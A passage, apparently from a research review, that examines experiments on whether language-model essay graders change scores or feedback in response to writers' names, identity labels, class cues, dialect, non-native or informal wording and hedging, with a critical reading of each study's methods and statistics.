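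*Dollar General or Whole Foods?* (2026) tests class more directly, using maths homework. One version mentions Whole Foods, a Tesla and violin recitals, while the other mentions Dollar General, a pickup truck and quinceañeras (Latin American celebrations of a girl's 15th birthday, so also a cue to ethnicity). Eight models graded each version 30 times. On average, they gave the second version 1.4 points less, but without Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave it 10.2 points less, the average difference would be under 0.2 points. GPT-4 Turbo gave it 2.1 points less.

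Five models showed no difference because they gave every piece of work full marks, although only four of the six answers were correct. Their results are therefore not evidence of fairness. Gemini 2.0 Flash's result is more worrying, but it comes from one invented piece of homework and an older model.

### Full profiles and higher scores

*Fairness and Consistency in AI Writing Assessment* (2026) reports a larger experiment, which used texts by 652 adolescents aged 13 to 16. They had written the texts during a trial of a mental health programme, in answer to three questions about personal growth. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 scored the texts out of 100 in May 2025, with and without a rubric and with and without a profile of the writer. The profiles included race, gender identity, sexual orientation, income and religion. The researchers simulated income and religion because the trial had not recorded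 them.

Adding a profile to a prompt without a rubric raised scores by an average of 2.2 points. The increase was significant for several groups:

- White writers, by 1.7 points
- Hispanic or Latino writers, by 1.8 points
- mixed-race writers, by 2.2 points
- transgender and gender-diverse writers, by 2.2 points
- lesbian, gay, bisexual and queer writers, by 1.7 points

The changes for Asian and Black writers were not significant.

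The study's results by race are weak evidence for its suggestion that newer models may be overcorrecting by inflating the scores of marginalised groups. White and Hispanic writers gained almost exactly the same amount, and Black writers had no significant gain. The researchers presented each text only with its writer's own race or with no profile, so any difference between the groups' gains could come from the texts. A general leniency towards writers with a profile fits the results better, and would be similar to the ChatGPT 3.5 experiment, where any mention of race raised scores.

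Adding a rubric without a profile lowered scores by 3.0 points compared with the plain prompt. Adding both raised scores by 0.5 points, which was not a significant difference, and the study describes the two effects as offsetting each other. These figures imply that the profile added about 3.5 points when the rubric was present, more than the 2.2 points it added without the rubric, so the rubric made the models harsher but apparently no less responsive to who the writer was.

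*Fairness vs. Overcorrection*, a later abstract on the same data, therefore recommends keeping scoring tools separate from information about identity. It also reports that the profiles affected DeepSeek more than ChatGPT.

*Feedback or Filtering?* (2026) added Gemini 2.5 Pro to the comparison, without a rubric. Gemini's scores rose the most when it had the profiles, by 1.01 standard deviations if the reported effect size is a standard one. The models' explanations emphasised emotional insight without profiles and focused more on grammar, structure and clarity with them. One blunt answer was praised for honesty when it was anonymous and criticised for disengagement when the model had a profile. Single examples like this are weak evidence, because a model can explain its score differently on a second run with the same prompt.

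These texts averaged only 109 words, and 79% of the writers were lesbian, gay, bisexual or queer. The profiles could affect scores differently for a class's argumentative essays. The profiles also combined several characteristics, so the experiment cannot show which of them raised the scores.

### Two students with equal results

In *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models*, Baldwin (2025) asked a model to choose which of two students should receive a maths award, based on their answers to 20 multiple-choice questions from a US national test for 4th grade. Baldwin always paired students with the same total score, although they usually got different questions right. Only the names indicated race. One student had a name common among white women, such as Mary or Susan, and the other had a name common among Black women, such as Latoya or Lakisha.

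If Mary has answered the harder questions correctly and Latoya the easier ones, a model might reasonably prefer Mary's paper. Baldwin therefore also swapped their answers, and ran both versions with the names in both orders. Across each set of four prompts, each name appeared equally often with each answer sheet and in each position, so a consistent preference could come only from the names. With 125 pairs of answer sheets at each of four score levels, this made 2,000 prompts per model.

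GPT-3.5 chose a student in 1,596 cases and picked the one with the Black-associated name 66.5% of the time. It did so even when both students had perfect scores and nothing distinguished them. When Baldwin asked it to explain its choices, it withdrew more than 90% of them. GPT-4 declined to choose in 72% of cases. It picked the student with the Black-associated name in 51.3% of its 567 choices. With a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points, this result is consistent with no preference or a slight one, and a strong preference is unlikely.

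A forced choice exaggerates small preferences. If a model rated one student a hundredth of a point higher every time, it could pick that student in every tie, yet an ordinary score would hardly change. GPT-3.5's two-to-one preference therefore doesn't show how many points a name would add to an essay. A researcher could still apply the method to essays by giving a model pairs with equal human scores, asking which is better, and swapping the names and the order in the same way. Because each essay would carry both names, errors in the human scores would not create a false preference.

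GPT-3.5 favoured students whose names implied that they were Black, but in the earlier experiment ChatGPT 3.5 gave lower scores to students from an inner-city school, which can imply the same thing. The tasks differed, so the results don't strictly conflict, but they make it hard to argue that the model simply penalised implied blackness. Baldwin suggests that GPT-3.5 may have overcorrected for known biases, or treated an equal result as a sign of greater aptitude in a Black student who had probably faced more obstacles.

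In *Name of Thrones*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo also study how models rank students by first and last names. They examine perceived status, which could influence a score but is different from one.

### Feedback that changes with the label

Two of the most detailed experiments measure feedback rather than scores. *Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) used 600 persuasive essays by 8th graders from PERSUADE, half about compulsory community service and half about whether a landform on Mars was natural. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B commented on each essay, first without information about the pupil and then with one of 12 labels. The labels covered race, gender, achievement, motivation, learning disability and English language learner (ELL) status.

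To find what changed, the researchers compared how often each word appeared under different labels. They kept words with a statistically significant difference in more than one model, removed those that reflected the essay topic, and chose the 20 most distinctive for each group. They then calculated what percentage of the feedback's words were these words, excluding common words and topic words from the total.

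| Label | Some of the distinctive words | Share without a label | Increase with the label, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | powerful, experience, systemic | 1.0% | 1.9 |
| Hispanic | cultural, family, English | 1.7% | 2.0 |
| Asian | respect, academic, mindful | 2.4% | 1.4 |
| Female | love, empathy, feel | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| ELL | formal, spelling, vocabulary | 4.9% | 3.8 |
| Learning disability | try, easier, shorter | 3.3% | 3.3 |
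| Unmotivated | let's, great, interesting | 5.8% | 4.3 |
| Low achievement | spelling, error, unclear | 10.6% | 2.4 |

Although the essays were the same, pupils labeled "Black" received more praise and more encouragement to draw on personal experience, while those labeled "Hispanic" received more corrections of their English. Comments for pupils labeled "White" focused more on evidence and argument. Tan and colleagues worry that some pupils would get praise instead of criticism that could improve their writing.

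The percentages probably overstate the changes somewhat, because the researchers chose words that were unusually common under a label and then measured how common they were in the same feedback. Some of those words will have ranked near the top partly by chance. Choosing the words from feedback on half the essays and measuring them in feedback on the other half would correct for this. Some of the effect would probably remain, since the changes were large and the themes were similar in all four models.

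The prompt also included an instruction to give feedback that would "best address the student's needs". Extra comments on vocabulary for an English learner may therefore follow from that instruction, even if they crowd out comments on the argument. The instruction is a much weaker justification for changing feedback by race, because a teacher cannot tell from a pupil's race what the pupil needs to learn. Some of the change may come from mentioning any race, because the "White" label also increased the share of words distinctive of the "Black" condition, by about 0.35 percentage points.

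The researchers also tried replacing the labels with names. Black-associated names made the "Black" words more common, and names that were not white or not male slightly increased the words associated with learning disability and low motivation. These effects were smaller and less consistent than those of the labels, and often noisy. The labels often had about ten times the effect of the writers' actual characteristics, so feedback without labels probably varies much less than the table suggests.

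*Marked Pedagogies* is good evidence that labels change what these models write to pupils, but it cannot show whether labels change scores, or in which direction. A model could write warmer comments for one pupil and still give both pupils the same score, or it could lower a score without changing its tone.

### Gendered words and a baseline for chance

The second feedback experiment, *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* by Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026), dates from November 2025 and tested gender in two ways. The researchers took 600 ASAP 2.0 essays that contained gendered words. In 300 they replaced male words with female ones, such as "he" with "she" and "Cowboys" with "Cowgirls", and in the other 300 they did the reverse. These words usually refer to people in the essay, so they are at most an indirect hint about the writer. In a separate test, the researchers left the essays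 unchanged and told the models that the writer was John from an all-boys school, Emily from an all-girls school or Alex from a mixed school.

Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote feedback. The researchers converted each piece of feedback into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the distances between embeddings. A greater distance means the feedback differs more in meaning or wording. They then compared these distances with the ones they got after randomly shuffling the feedback between groups.

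Changing male words to female ones shifted the feedback in all six models, with effect sizes (Cohen's d) of 0.26 to 0.29, but the reverse change had almost no effect. When the prompt stated the writer's gender, the effect of switching between John and Emily was 0.20 for GPT-5 mini, 0.62 for GPT-4o mini and 1.19 for Llama 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no effect.

Du and colleagues submitted 300 unchanged essays a second time to measure random variation. The average distance differed from the shuffled average by at most 0.0003, compared with 0.0075 to 0.0107 when male words were changed to female ones. On this measure, chance variation between runs is far too small to explain the result.

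But the baseline is less reassuring than it appears. For GPT-5 mini, the average distance was 0.1610 between two sets of comments on the same essays and 0.1612 after shuffling, when most pairs should have involved different essays. Two comments on one essay about driverless cars should be much closer to each other than to a comment on an essay about Venus. The nearly equal distances suggest either that the calculation did not match the comments by essay or that the measure barely detects which essay a comment is about.

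The distances can also reflect harmless changes. Feedback that quotes an essay will contain "she" where the essay does, and feedback for Emily may begin with her name. That could explain why, in the three models that reacted, the feedback for John and Emily also differed from the feedback for Alex. It does not explain why only one direction of word replacement had an effect, which the researchers call surprising. However, the two directions used different essays, and gendered words may be more central to one set than to the other. A fairer comparison would use three versions of each set: the original, one with all gendered words male, and one with all of them female.

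Du and colleagues also read some of the feedback and report more suggestions that left the choice to the pupil, such as "you could explore", under male cues and more directive language under female cues. This difference is more meaningful than distance alone, but like *Marked Pedagogies*, the study has no scores.

### From a prompt to a classroom

Scoring one passage many times makes an experiment look more precise than it is. Suppose a cue's effect varies from essay to essay with a standard deviation of 2 points, and repeated scores for the same essay have a standard deviation of 3. Scoring one essay 50 times with each cue gives a 95% margin of error of about 4 points for the average effect across essays. Scoring 50 different essays once with each cue takes the same 100 runs and gives a margin of about 1.3 points. The music test used only one passage, so even a clear effect there would not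 show how a model treats pupils' writing in general.

Effect sizes from repeated runs are also easy to misread. In the maths homework test, GPT-4 Turbo's difference of 2.1 points out of 100 gave a Cohen's d of 0.88, which researchers usually call large. That calculation divides the difference by the standard deviation of the model's repeated scores for one piece of work. The ETS thresholds of 0.10 and 0.15 are based on the standard deviation of different pupils' scores, which is much larger, so the 0.88 can't be compared with them.

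Explicit labels can also miss bias, because developers train models to avoid openly biased answers. Baldwin chose names after finding that GPT-3.5 was less likely to pick a student, and more likely to call race irrelevant, when the prompt stated race. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that models can pass explicit tests of social bias and still show implicit biases. A model that gives writers labeled "Black" and "White" equal scores may therefore still change its scores in response to a name or a school. Warr and colleagues suspect that OpenAI added safeguards for explicit mentions of race, but say they cannot prove it.

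The direction of the effect also varies. ChatGPT 3.5 gave higher scores when a prompt mentioned race and lower scores when it mentioned an inner-city school, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 gave higher scores to writers with a profile. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to Detect Bias in Large Language Models* describes a hiring experiment with 11 models in which women and minorities received slightly higher ratings. The evidence that identity information can change a model's judgement is much stronger than the evidence that it consistently harms one group.

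Many AI graders receive no description of the writer, because the teacher pastes in only the essay. As The Hechinger Report notes, teachers are unlikely to tell an AI system a pupil's race, but school databases and learning platforms often hold details such as language status and past achievement. If a grading product adds these to its prompts automatically, the label experiments are directly relevant, and the teacher may not know the model has these details.

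None of these experiments changes only the name on an essay and measures the score from a model released in 2026. *Teacher Biases and AI*, a trial registered by researchers at Yale, Heriot-Watt and Monash, comes closer to classroom use. It randomly varies both the name on a pupil's handwritten work and whether the teacher has access to a chatbot while marking. The trial was due to run from January to July 2026. It could show whether access to a chatbot increases or reduces the effect of a name on the teacher's final mark.

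## Experiments that change the wording but not the content

Even without a name or label, an essay's wording can hint at the writer's background. To measure the effect of wording, researchers rewrite an answer with grammar errors, informal language or non-native phrasing, and try to keep the argument the same. A model scores both versions, and the wording penalty is the average drop in score from the original to the rewrite. Like the experiments with names, this design needs no human scores. However, a rewrite can weaken the argument, in which case a lower score may be correct.

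An early study of this kind, by Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, includes an English learner's essay about opening a shop and three rewrites by GPT-4 Turbo. One phrase changes as follows:

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Original | "because ive awlays had a passhine for shoes" |
| Errors corrected | "because I've always had a passion for shoes" |
| More elaborate | "fueled by an enduring zeal for exclusive footwear" |
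| Simpler | "I have always loved shoes" |

The correction changes only the spelling and punctuation. The elaborate version also turns "shoes" into "exclusive footwear", which is not quite the same claim.

### Llama and Qwen on rewritten answers

In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) report the most direct test of how models score rewritten essays. They wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, Python programming and argumentative writing on social topics. They then rewrote each answer in three ways, making 180 rewrites. The informal version of one algebra answer begins "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides", and the non-native version includes "2x is becoming 8". The paper prints no essay alongside its rewrite, so readers cannot judge the essay rewrites.

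Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B scored every version on a scale of 1 to 10, with the temperature at or near zero. The prompt told them to judge content and not to take points off for grammar, spelling, punctuation, style, or informal or non-standard English. Both models still gave the rewritten essays lower scores.

| Change to the essay | Llama's average penalty | Essays Llama marked down | Qwen's average penalty | Essays Qwen marked down |
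|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 12 of 20 | 0.30 | 6 of 20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 19 or 20 | 0.90 | 18 of 20 |
| Informal language | 1.90 | 19 or 20 | 1.20 | 19 or 20 |

Jadhav and colleagues report the averages, and the numbers of essays behind them can be worked out from the effect sizes. Cohen's d here is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the 20 losses. For Llama and informal language, the average loss is 1.90 points and d is 4.25, so the standard deviation is about 0.45. Only two sets of whole-number losses fit these figures. Either 16 essays lost two points, three lost one and one lost three, or 19 lost two points and one lost nothing.

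The d of 4.25 is so large partly because the penalty hardly varied. The penalty looks more like a fixed deduction for tone than a separate judgement of each argument.

In mathematics and programming, the average change across the six conditions was only about 0.07 points for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. The only statistically significant result among the 12 was a loss of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in Qwen's mathematics scores. With 12 tests, one significant result could easily be due to chance.

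The researchers attribute the contrast to essays being more subjective. The rubric may also have contributed, because it reserved a 10 for perfectly correct and complete answers. A solved equation can meet that standard in any style, but an argument about a social topic has no single correct answer. Without specific criteria for claims and evidence, the models may have relied on their overall impression of the writing. The researchers did not test a more detailed essay rubric.

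Twenty essays are enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the main results. Llama's penalty of 1.35 points, for example, has a 95% margin of error of only about 0.27. The sample is much weaker evidence about pupils' essays in general, because the research team wrote all the originals and all were fairly good, with human scores from 7 to 10. Jadhav and colleagues also acknowledge that they applied the changes uniformly, without matching how often real writers at different levels use such language.

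### The missing comparison

Jadhav and colleagues describe their results as a failure of "prompt-based debiasing", but they never ran the test without the instructions to ignore style, so they cannot say whether those instructions helped. With the instructions, Llama took 1.90 points off informal essays. If it would have taken off four points without them, the instructions removed more than half of the penalty. If it would have taken off 1.90 points anyway, they had no effect, and if it would have taken off only one point, they increased the penalty, perhaps by drawing attention to style.

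The missing test requires scores for both the originals and the rewrites with and without the instructions. The effect of the instructions is then:

reduction = (penalty without the instructions) − (penalty with them)

For this design, that means only 240 more scores per model. *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems* (Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues, 2025) shows that including the originals is essential. The researchers collected 394 mathematics answers in which American pupils had used grammatical features found in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar. They then made copies with one dialect feature changed to standard English. GPT-4o scored both versions from 0 to 4, first with a prompt that did not mention dialect and then with one that listed the features and told it not to mark them down.

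| Prompt | Average for the pupils' wording | Average for the standardised copies |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of dialect | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| Told to ignore dialect | 1.70 | 1.67 |

The pupils' original answers gained 0.34 points with the second prompt, but the standardised copies gained nearly as much, so most of the increase was probably due to general leniency rather than the removal of a dialect penalty. The second prompt also dropped the requirement that an answer include a complete explanation to earn a 4, which alone could have raised scores. Siedahmed and colleagues suggest that the slightly larger gain for the original answers may reflect bias, but they did not test whether the difference between the two gains was statistically significant.

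### Checking that the argument stays the same

Jadhav and colleagues gave each question one human score, so no human rater scored the rewritten essays separately. An informal rewrite can easily lose part of an argument. In this invented example, both sentences oppose a phone ban:

- Formal: "A total ban would punish pupils who need a phone to translate."
- Informal: "banning phones is kinda dumb cause some kids use them to translate"

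The first sentence states who would suffer and why, while the second says that some pupils find phones useful and calls the ban "kinda dumb". A rater who ignored style could still prefer the first.

Even small, careful edits can change the content. One pupil in Siedahmed and colleagues' data wrote "no one can't pay no more than 12$ dollars". In a dialect that repeats negatives for agreement, this means that nobody can pay more than 12 dollars. Standardising the sentence changed it to "any one can pay more than 12$ dollars", which means the opposite. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports a similar problem with short answers. Replacing words with synonyms reduced a model's reliability more than the other wording changes did, and some of the substitutions changed the meaning.

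The near-uniform losses in the essay experiment are some evidence against this explanation. If the rewrites had damaged some arguments more than others, the losses should have varied more. But the losses would also be nearly uniform if the model gave almost every good essay an 8 and almost every informal one a 6, even if some arguments were damaged more than others.

Wang and colleagues checked their rewrites by comparing each one's embedding with that of the original essay. The similarity was about 0.94 for corrected essays, 0.82 to 0.85 for simplified ones and 0.75 to 0.76 for elaborate ones, where 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. Comparing embeddings can detect a large change of topic but may miss a reversed claim. It would be better to ask raters who don't know the purpose of the experiment to score only the argument in each version.

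Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tried more thoroughly to preserve content in *Style over Substance?*, although they used research papers instead of school essays. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to an AI conference in "native" and "non-native" versions. The native versions had a wider vocabulary and more varied sentences, but neither version had grammar errors. On AlignScore, an automated measure of whether two texts agree on the facts, the native versions averaged 0.96 and the non-native ones 0.98, close to the maximum of 1.

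Six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, reviewed the papers and rated them from 1 to 10. The average ratings for native and non-native versions differed by at most about 0.1 points. GPT-5.5 rated the native version higher for 17% of papers, the non-native version higher for 14%, and both versions the same for the other 69%.

To test whether the rewrites were too subtle for the models to detect, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three models to give substantial weight to linguistic style. GPT-5.5 then preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, Claude 4.3 times as often, and Gemini 2.2 times as often. The models could therefore distinguish the versions, but the difference hardly affected their ratings under ordinary instructions.

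This is compatible with the penalties from Llama and Qwen. Jadhav and colleagues' non-native essays contained misused articles, unusual prepositions and literal translations, while the research papers did not. Visible mistakes and odd phrases may lower scores more than a narrow vocabulary does. The models and tasks also differed, so confirming this would require testing both kinds of rewrite on the same essays.

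Cautious wording had a much stronger effect on the reviews. In a second pair of rewrites, one version used confident language and the other used many hedges, such as "may" and "appears". All six models rated the cautious version lower on average, by 0.1 to 0.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 placed 21.0% of the papers above the acceptance threshold only in their confident version, and 2.8% only in their cautious version. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that hedged answers to interview questions received ratings 25.6% lower on average.

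Hedges are also part of a claim's meaning, so some of this penalty may be justified. In one of the printed rewrites, the confident version describes a method as working "while preserving" a paper's content, and the cautious version uses "while seeking to preserve", which is a weaker claim. The cautious papers had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals, and their AlignScore was lower, at 0.90.

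Hedging could also affect English learners' scores. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite research that found that native and non-native writers express certainty differently. A learner who writes "I think maybe" out of habit could therefore score lower than a writer who makes an equally strong argument without hedging. Rewritten essays should keep the same number and strength of hedges unless the experiment is about hedging.

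### When a wording penalty is bias

Wang and colleagues measured reactions much like those in Jadhav and colleagues' study but treated them as a strength. They compared the rubrics for ELLIPSE and four major English tests (IELTS, TOEFL iBT, TOEIC and PTE Academic) and found that all five reward accurate language, varied vocabulary and sentences, and good organisation. They then changed the test essays from TOEFL11 and ELLIPSE in eight ways to see whether models' scores moved in the direction the rubrics require. The table shows some of the average score changes for TOEFL11 on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 were given no sample essays, while BERT was trained on scored ones.

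| Change to the essay | BERT | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | +1.03 | +0.92 | +0.64 |
| Misspellings added | −0.92 | −0.80 | −0.56 |
| Subject–verb agreement errors added | −0.22 | −0.35 | −0.24 |
| Language made more elaborate | +0.42 | +0.66 | +1.19 |
| Language made simpler | −0.69 | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| All sentences shuffled | −0.01 | −0.29 | −0.19 |

A wording penalty is legitimate only if the rubric covers the feature that caused it. These rubrics cover spelling, so lower scores for misspellings are correct. Jadhav and colleagues' prompt excluded spelling and style, so lowering scores for misspellings was an error in their study.

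*Pass or Fail?* (2026) gives an example from a Greek national exam in Modern Greek, taken at about age 18. The scoring prompt tells the model to consider spelling, grammar and syntax, and to give 0.75 out of 1 to an answer that is correct in meaning but has a minor language error. Deducting a quarter of a point is what the examiner asked for here, but the same deduction would be unfair in a history test that assesses only knowledge and reasoning.

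If a rubric covers both language and ideas, any deduction for a change in wording should fall only on language. The rubric for English learners in *The Crutch or the Ceiling?* (2026) lets researchers check this because it scores content, language and organisation separately, with grammar, spelling and tone under language. With a single overall score, they could not tell which part fell.

The size of the penalty matters too. If a history rubric reserved two of its ten points for written expression, Llama's deduction of 1.90 for informal language would remove nearly all of them, even if the essay was clear and correctly spelled. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, misspelling roughly 15% of the words lowered GPT-4 Turbo's scores nearly three times as much as putting all the sentences in random order. An English test should deduct for both, but that ratio would be hard to justify under a rubric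 that values organisation. Llama 3's bonus of 1.19 points for elaborate language is also questionable, since phrases such as "enduring zeal" are not clearly better writing.

Some language model scorers separate content from spelling fairly well. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) examined a scoring system for situational judgement tests, in which people explain how they would handle a described situation. Writing skill is usually irrelevant to what these tests measure. Spelling errors noticeably affected the scores only when more than 30% of characters were wrong, whereas earlier studies had found large effects on human raters. This suggests that language model scorers need not penalize surface errors, although content may be easier to separate from style in an answer about a workplace problem than in an argumentative essay.

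### African American English and other dialects

Dialect complicates these judgements because an apparent error may follow the dialect's rules. Siedahmed and colleagues explain that in African American English, "She be busy" means she is busy all the time, while "She busy" means she is busy now. A scorer that treats "be" as a typing mistake misses the writer's distinction. It could still mark "be" as an error under a rubric that requires standard English, but not under one about ideas.

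Ocumpaugh, Liu and Zambrano tested essays with and without dialect features in *Language Models and Dialect Differences* (2025). Earlier research had found that human raters penalised these features more heavily than bad writing. According to Siedahmed and colleagues, GPT-4's scores were slightly less biased than humans', but its feedback often misidentified parts of speech. Describing the dialect in the prompt, and asking GPT-4 to treat the essays as if pupils had been told to write in their own voice, reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. This is some evidence that instructions can help, which Jadhav and colleagues' experiment could not test.

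In the mathematics study, the gap between the pupils' answers and the standardised copies was not statistically significant with either prompt. That is weaker evidence of fairness than it may seem, for three reasons:

- The researchers changed only one dialect feature per answer, and many copies still contained others.
- The average score was below 1.4 with the ordinary prompt. The rubric gives any genuine attempt at least a 1, so many answers had little or nothing to lose.
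- The margin of error was about 0.11 points either way. This is roughly what a comparison of two unrelated sets of answers would give, so the test may not have benefited from the matched pairs.

Researchers have studied dialect more extensively outside schools, using a method first developed for speech. In the matched-guise technique, which dates from the 1960s, people rate recordings of one speaker saying the same phrase in different accents (Dalhousie News, *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?*, 2026). The written version uses sentences with the same meaning in different dialects.

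*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) used 260 sets of sentences in Standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten models with downloadable weights judged the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, and associated the dialects with different stereotypes. Including two Nigerian varieties helps separate reactions to race from reactions to a dialect's prestige. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian versions. Two native speakers checked them, but the sentences may still reflect how a model writes these varieties more than how people do.

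These judgements of character are only indirect evidence about essay scores, but the methods could transfer. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports stronger dialect bias when a model rates matched tweets together than when it rates them separately. A grader that compares essays in pairs could therefore react more strongly to dialect than one that scores each essay alone. Nobody has tested this on the essays in these experiments.

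*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) controls for ordinary mistakes by comparing dialect text with standard German in which about half the words had been randomly altered. Models showed stronger bias against the dialect than against the altered text on every trait except friendliness, so they were not merely treating dialect as bad spelling. An essay experiment could use the same comparison, with one version in standard English, one in dialect and one with an equal number of ordinary grammar errors. If the dialect version lost more points than the one with errors, a rubric's deduction for grammar would not explain the difference.

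## Whether models recognise the writer's background, and whether that changes the score

Llama and Qwen took points off essays with non-native phrasing even when instructed to ignore it. One possible explanation, the recognition hypothesis, is that the model infers from the wording that the writer is, say, a Korean speaker, and lowers the score as a result. The other is that the model reacts directly to features of the text, such as missing articles, and would take off just as much if a careless native speaker had written the same way.

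The recognition hypothesis holds only if the model can infer the writer's background, does so while scoring, and gives a different score as a result. There is strong evidence for the first condition and very little for the other two.

### GPT-4o's guesses about the writers

Yang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 5,592 PERSUADE essays on six topics. In separate sessions, they asked GPT-4o to label each writer as male, female or uncertain, to label the writer as native, non-native or uncertain, and to score the essay. They ran five paraphrased versions of each prompt, then took the majority label and averaged the scores.

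GPT-4o guessed the gender of only 4% to 14% of the writers on each topic, with an average accuracy of 92%. It guessed the language background of at least 97%, with an average accuracy of 82%.

That 82% is less impressive than it sounds, because native speakers wrote 90% of the essays. A program that always answered "native" would be more accurate than GPT-4o on five of the six topics.

| Topic | Share of native writers | GPT-4o's published accuracy | Non-native writers it recognised (estimate) | Native writers it called non-native (estimate) |
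|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer projects | 97% | 87% | 85% | 11% |
| Mandatory extracurricular activities | 93% | 79% | 72% | 13% |
| Cell phones at school | 96% | 79% | 70% | 11% |
| Grades for extracurricular activities | 95% | 75% | 61% | 10% |
| Community service | 96% | 84% | 84% | 16% |
| Distance learning | 75% | 86% | 86% | 14% |

The last two columns are estimates because the published accuracies do not seem to be the share of all essays classified correctly. For essays about grades for extracurricular activities, an accuracy of 75% would allow a weighted F1 score (another measure of correct classification) of at most about 0.84, but the paper reports 0.91. The two figures are consistent on all six topics if "accuracy" means the average of the success rates for native and non-native writers. Always answering "native" would score 50% on that measure, so GPT-4o was detecting a real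 difference.

GPT-4o also mislabelled many native speakers as non-native. By these estimates, it called about 1,090 writers non-native, but only about 460 of them were. Outside the distance learning topic, nearly four in five of the writers it called non-native were native speakers, according to the data.

Some of these may not be mistakes. The "native" group is everyone without ELL status, so it can include fluent writers with another first language. If GPT-4o identified such a writer as non-native from that language's influence on the essay, its answer would be counted as wrong.

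### Scoring errors and correct guesses

Yang and colleagues then compared the essays for which GPT-4o had correctly guessed the writer's background with the rest, which they called "unreliable". In the correct group, language background explained a statistically significant share of the variation in scoring errors on all three R² measures (OSA 0.020, OSD 0.055 and CSD 0.093), and errors were 0.213 points larger on average for non-native writers. In the unreliable group, none of the three measures was significant, and errors were 0.044 points larger for native writers.

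This contrast is weaker than it looks. The unreliable group contains only about 100 non-native writers, compared with about 460 in the correct group, so a similar bias would be harder to detect in the unreliable group. For gender, the measures were close to zero in both groups.

The researchers also fitted a regression to the scoring errors:

error = a + b₁ × non-native + b₂ × correct guess + b₃ × (non-native × correct guess)

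Across all six topics, a was 0.457, b₁ was −0.084, b₂ was −0.163 and b₃, the interaction, was 0.502. The interaction was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that GPT-4o's scoring errors for non-native writers increase when it correctly identifies them as non-native.

Adding up the coefficients gives the average error for each kind of writer and guess:

| Writer | GPT-4o's guess | Average error, all topics | Average error, distance learning |
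|---|---|---|---|
| Native | Native | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Native | Non-native or uncertain | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| Non-native | Native or uncertain | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Non-native | Non-native | 0.71 | 0.93 |

A correct guess is "native" for native writers and "non-native" for non-native writers, so the interaction combines two differences. Across all topics, the average error was 0.34 points higher for non-native writers whom GPT-4o recognised as non-native than for those it did not. Among native writers, the average error was 0.16 points higher for those GPT-4o failed to recognise than for those it recognised, and it had called nearly all of the unrecognised writers non-native. The two differences add up to the 0.50-point interaction.

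In essays on distance learning, the average scoring error was highest for native writers whom GPT-4o guessed were non-native. Among writers about whom GPT-4o made the same guess, the average error was slightly lower for non-native writers than for native ones. The errors therefore seem to depend more on GPT-4o's guess, or on whatever in the text led to it, than on the writer's actual status.

The overall figures also combine essays on different topics. Average errors were higher for everyone on distance learning, the topic most non-native writers wrote about. The gap in average error between correctly identified native and non-native writers is 0.42 points across all topics but 0.24 within distance learning.

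Other topics gave inconsistent results. The interaction was 0.66 for cell phones and 0.61 for community service, but only 0.08 for grades and −0.49 for mandatory extracurricular activities. Small numbers probably explain some of this, since GPT-4o failed to recognise only about 17 non-native writers on mandatory extracurricular activities and about four on summer projects.

### Whether the recognised writers lost points

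It is unclear from the paper whether GPT-4o gave the recognised non-native writers lower or higher scores than the human raters did. Some of the regression's average errors are negative, so the errors must have a direction, but Yang and colleagues do not say whether a positive error means that the human score was higher or that GPT-4o's was.

A positive error seems to mean that GPT-4o scored the essay too low, because the average error was positive on most topics and, in Johnson and Zhang's study, GPT-4o gave this type of essay much lower scores than the human raters did.

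The second clue is that CSD (0.093), which holds the human score constant, is larger than OSD (0.055). This suggests that the positive errors mean GPT-4o underscored English learners. Compression raises the scores of weaker groups, and English learners have lower human scores on average, so it would offset part of any penalty against them. If GPT-4o had overscored them, compression would explain part of the gap, and CSD should be smaller than OSD. Overscoring could produce these figures only if GPT-4o's scores were more spread out than the human scores or barely depended on essay quality, and both are unlikely.

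The recognised non-native writers therefore probably lost points. On distance learning, they lost about 0.24 points more than correctly identified native writers, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations, which is above the level at which ETS would investigate. The researchers could settle whether these writers lost points by publishing the average human and machine scores for each group.

### Recognition or weaker English

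Even if GPT-4o penalised these writers, it may not have done so because it recognised them. The non-native writers it identified probably made more visible language errors than those it missed, and the same is likely true of the native writers it called non-native. If GPT-4o deducts more for such errors than human raters do, the average scoring errors would look similar to those in the table. The regression does not include the number of language errors or the human score, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

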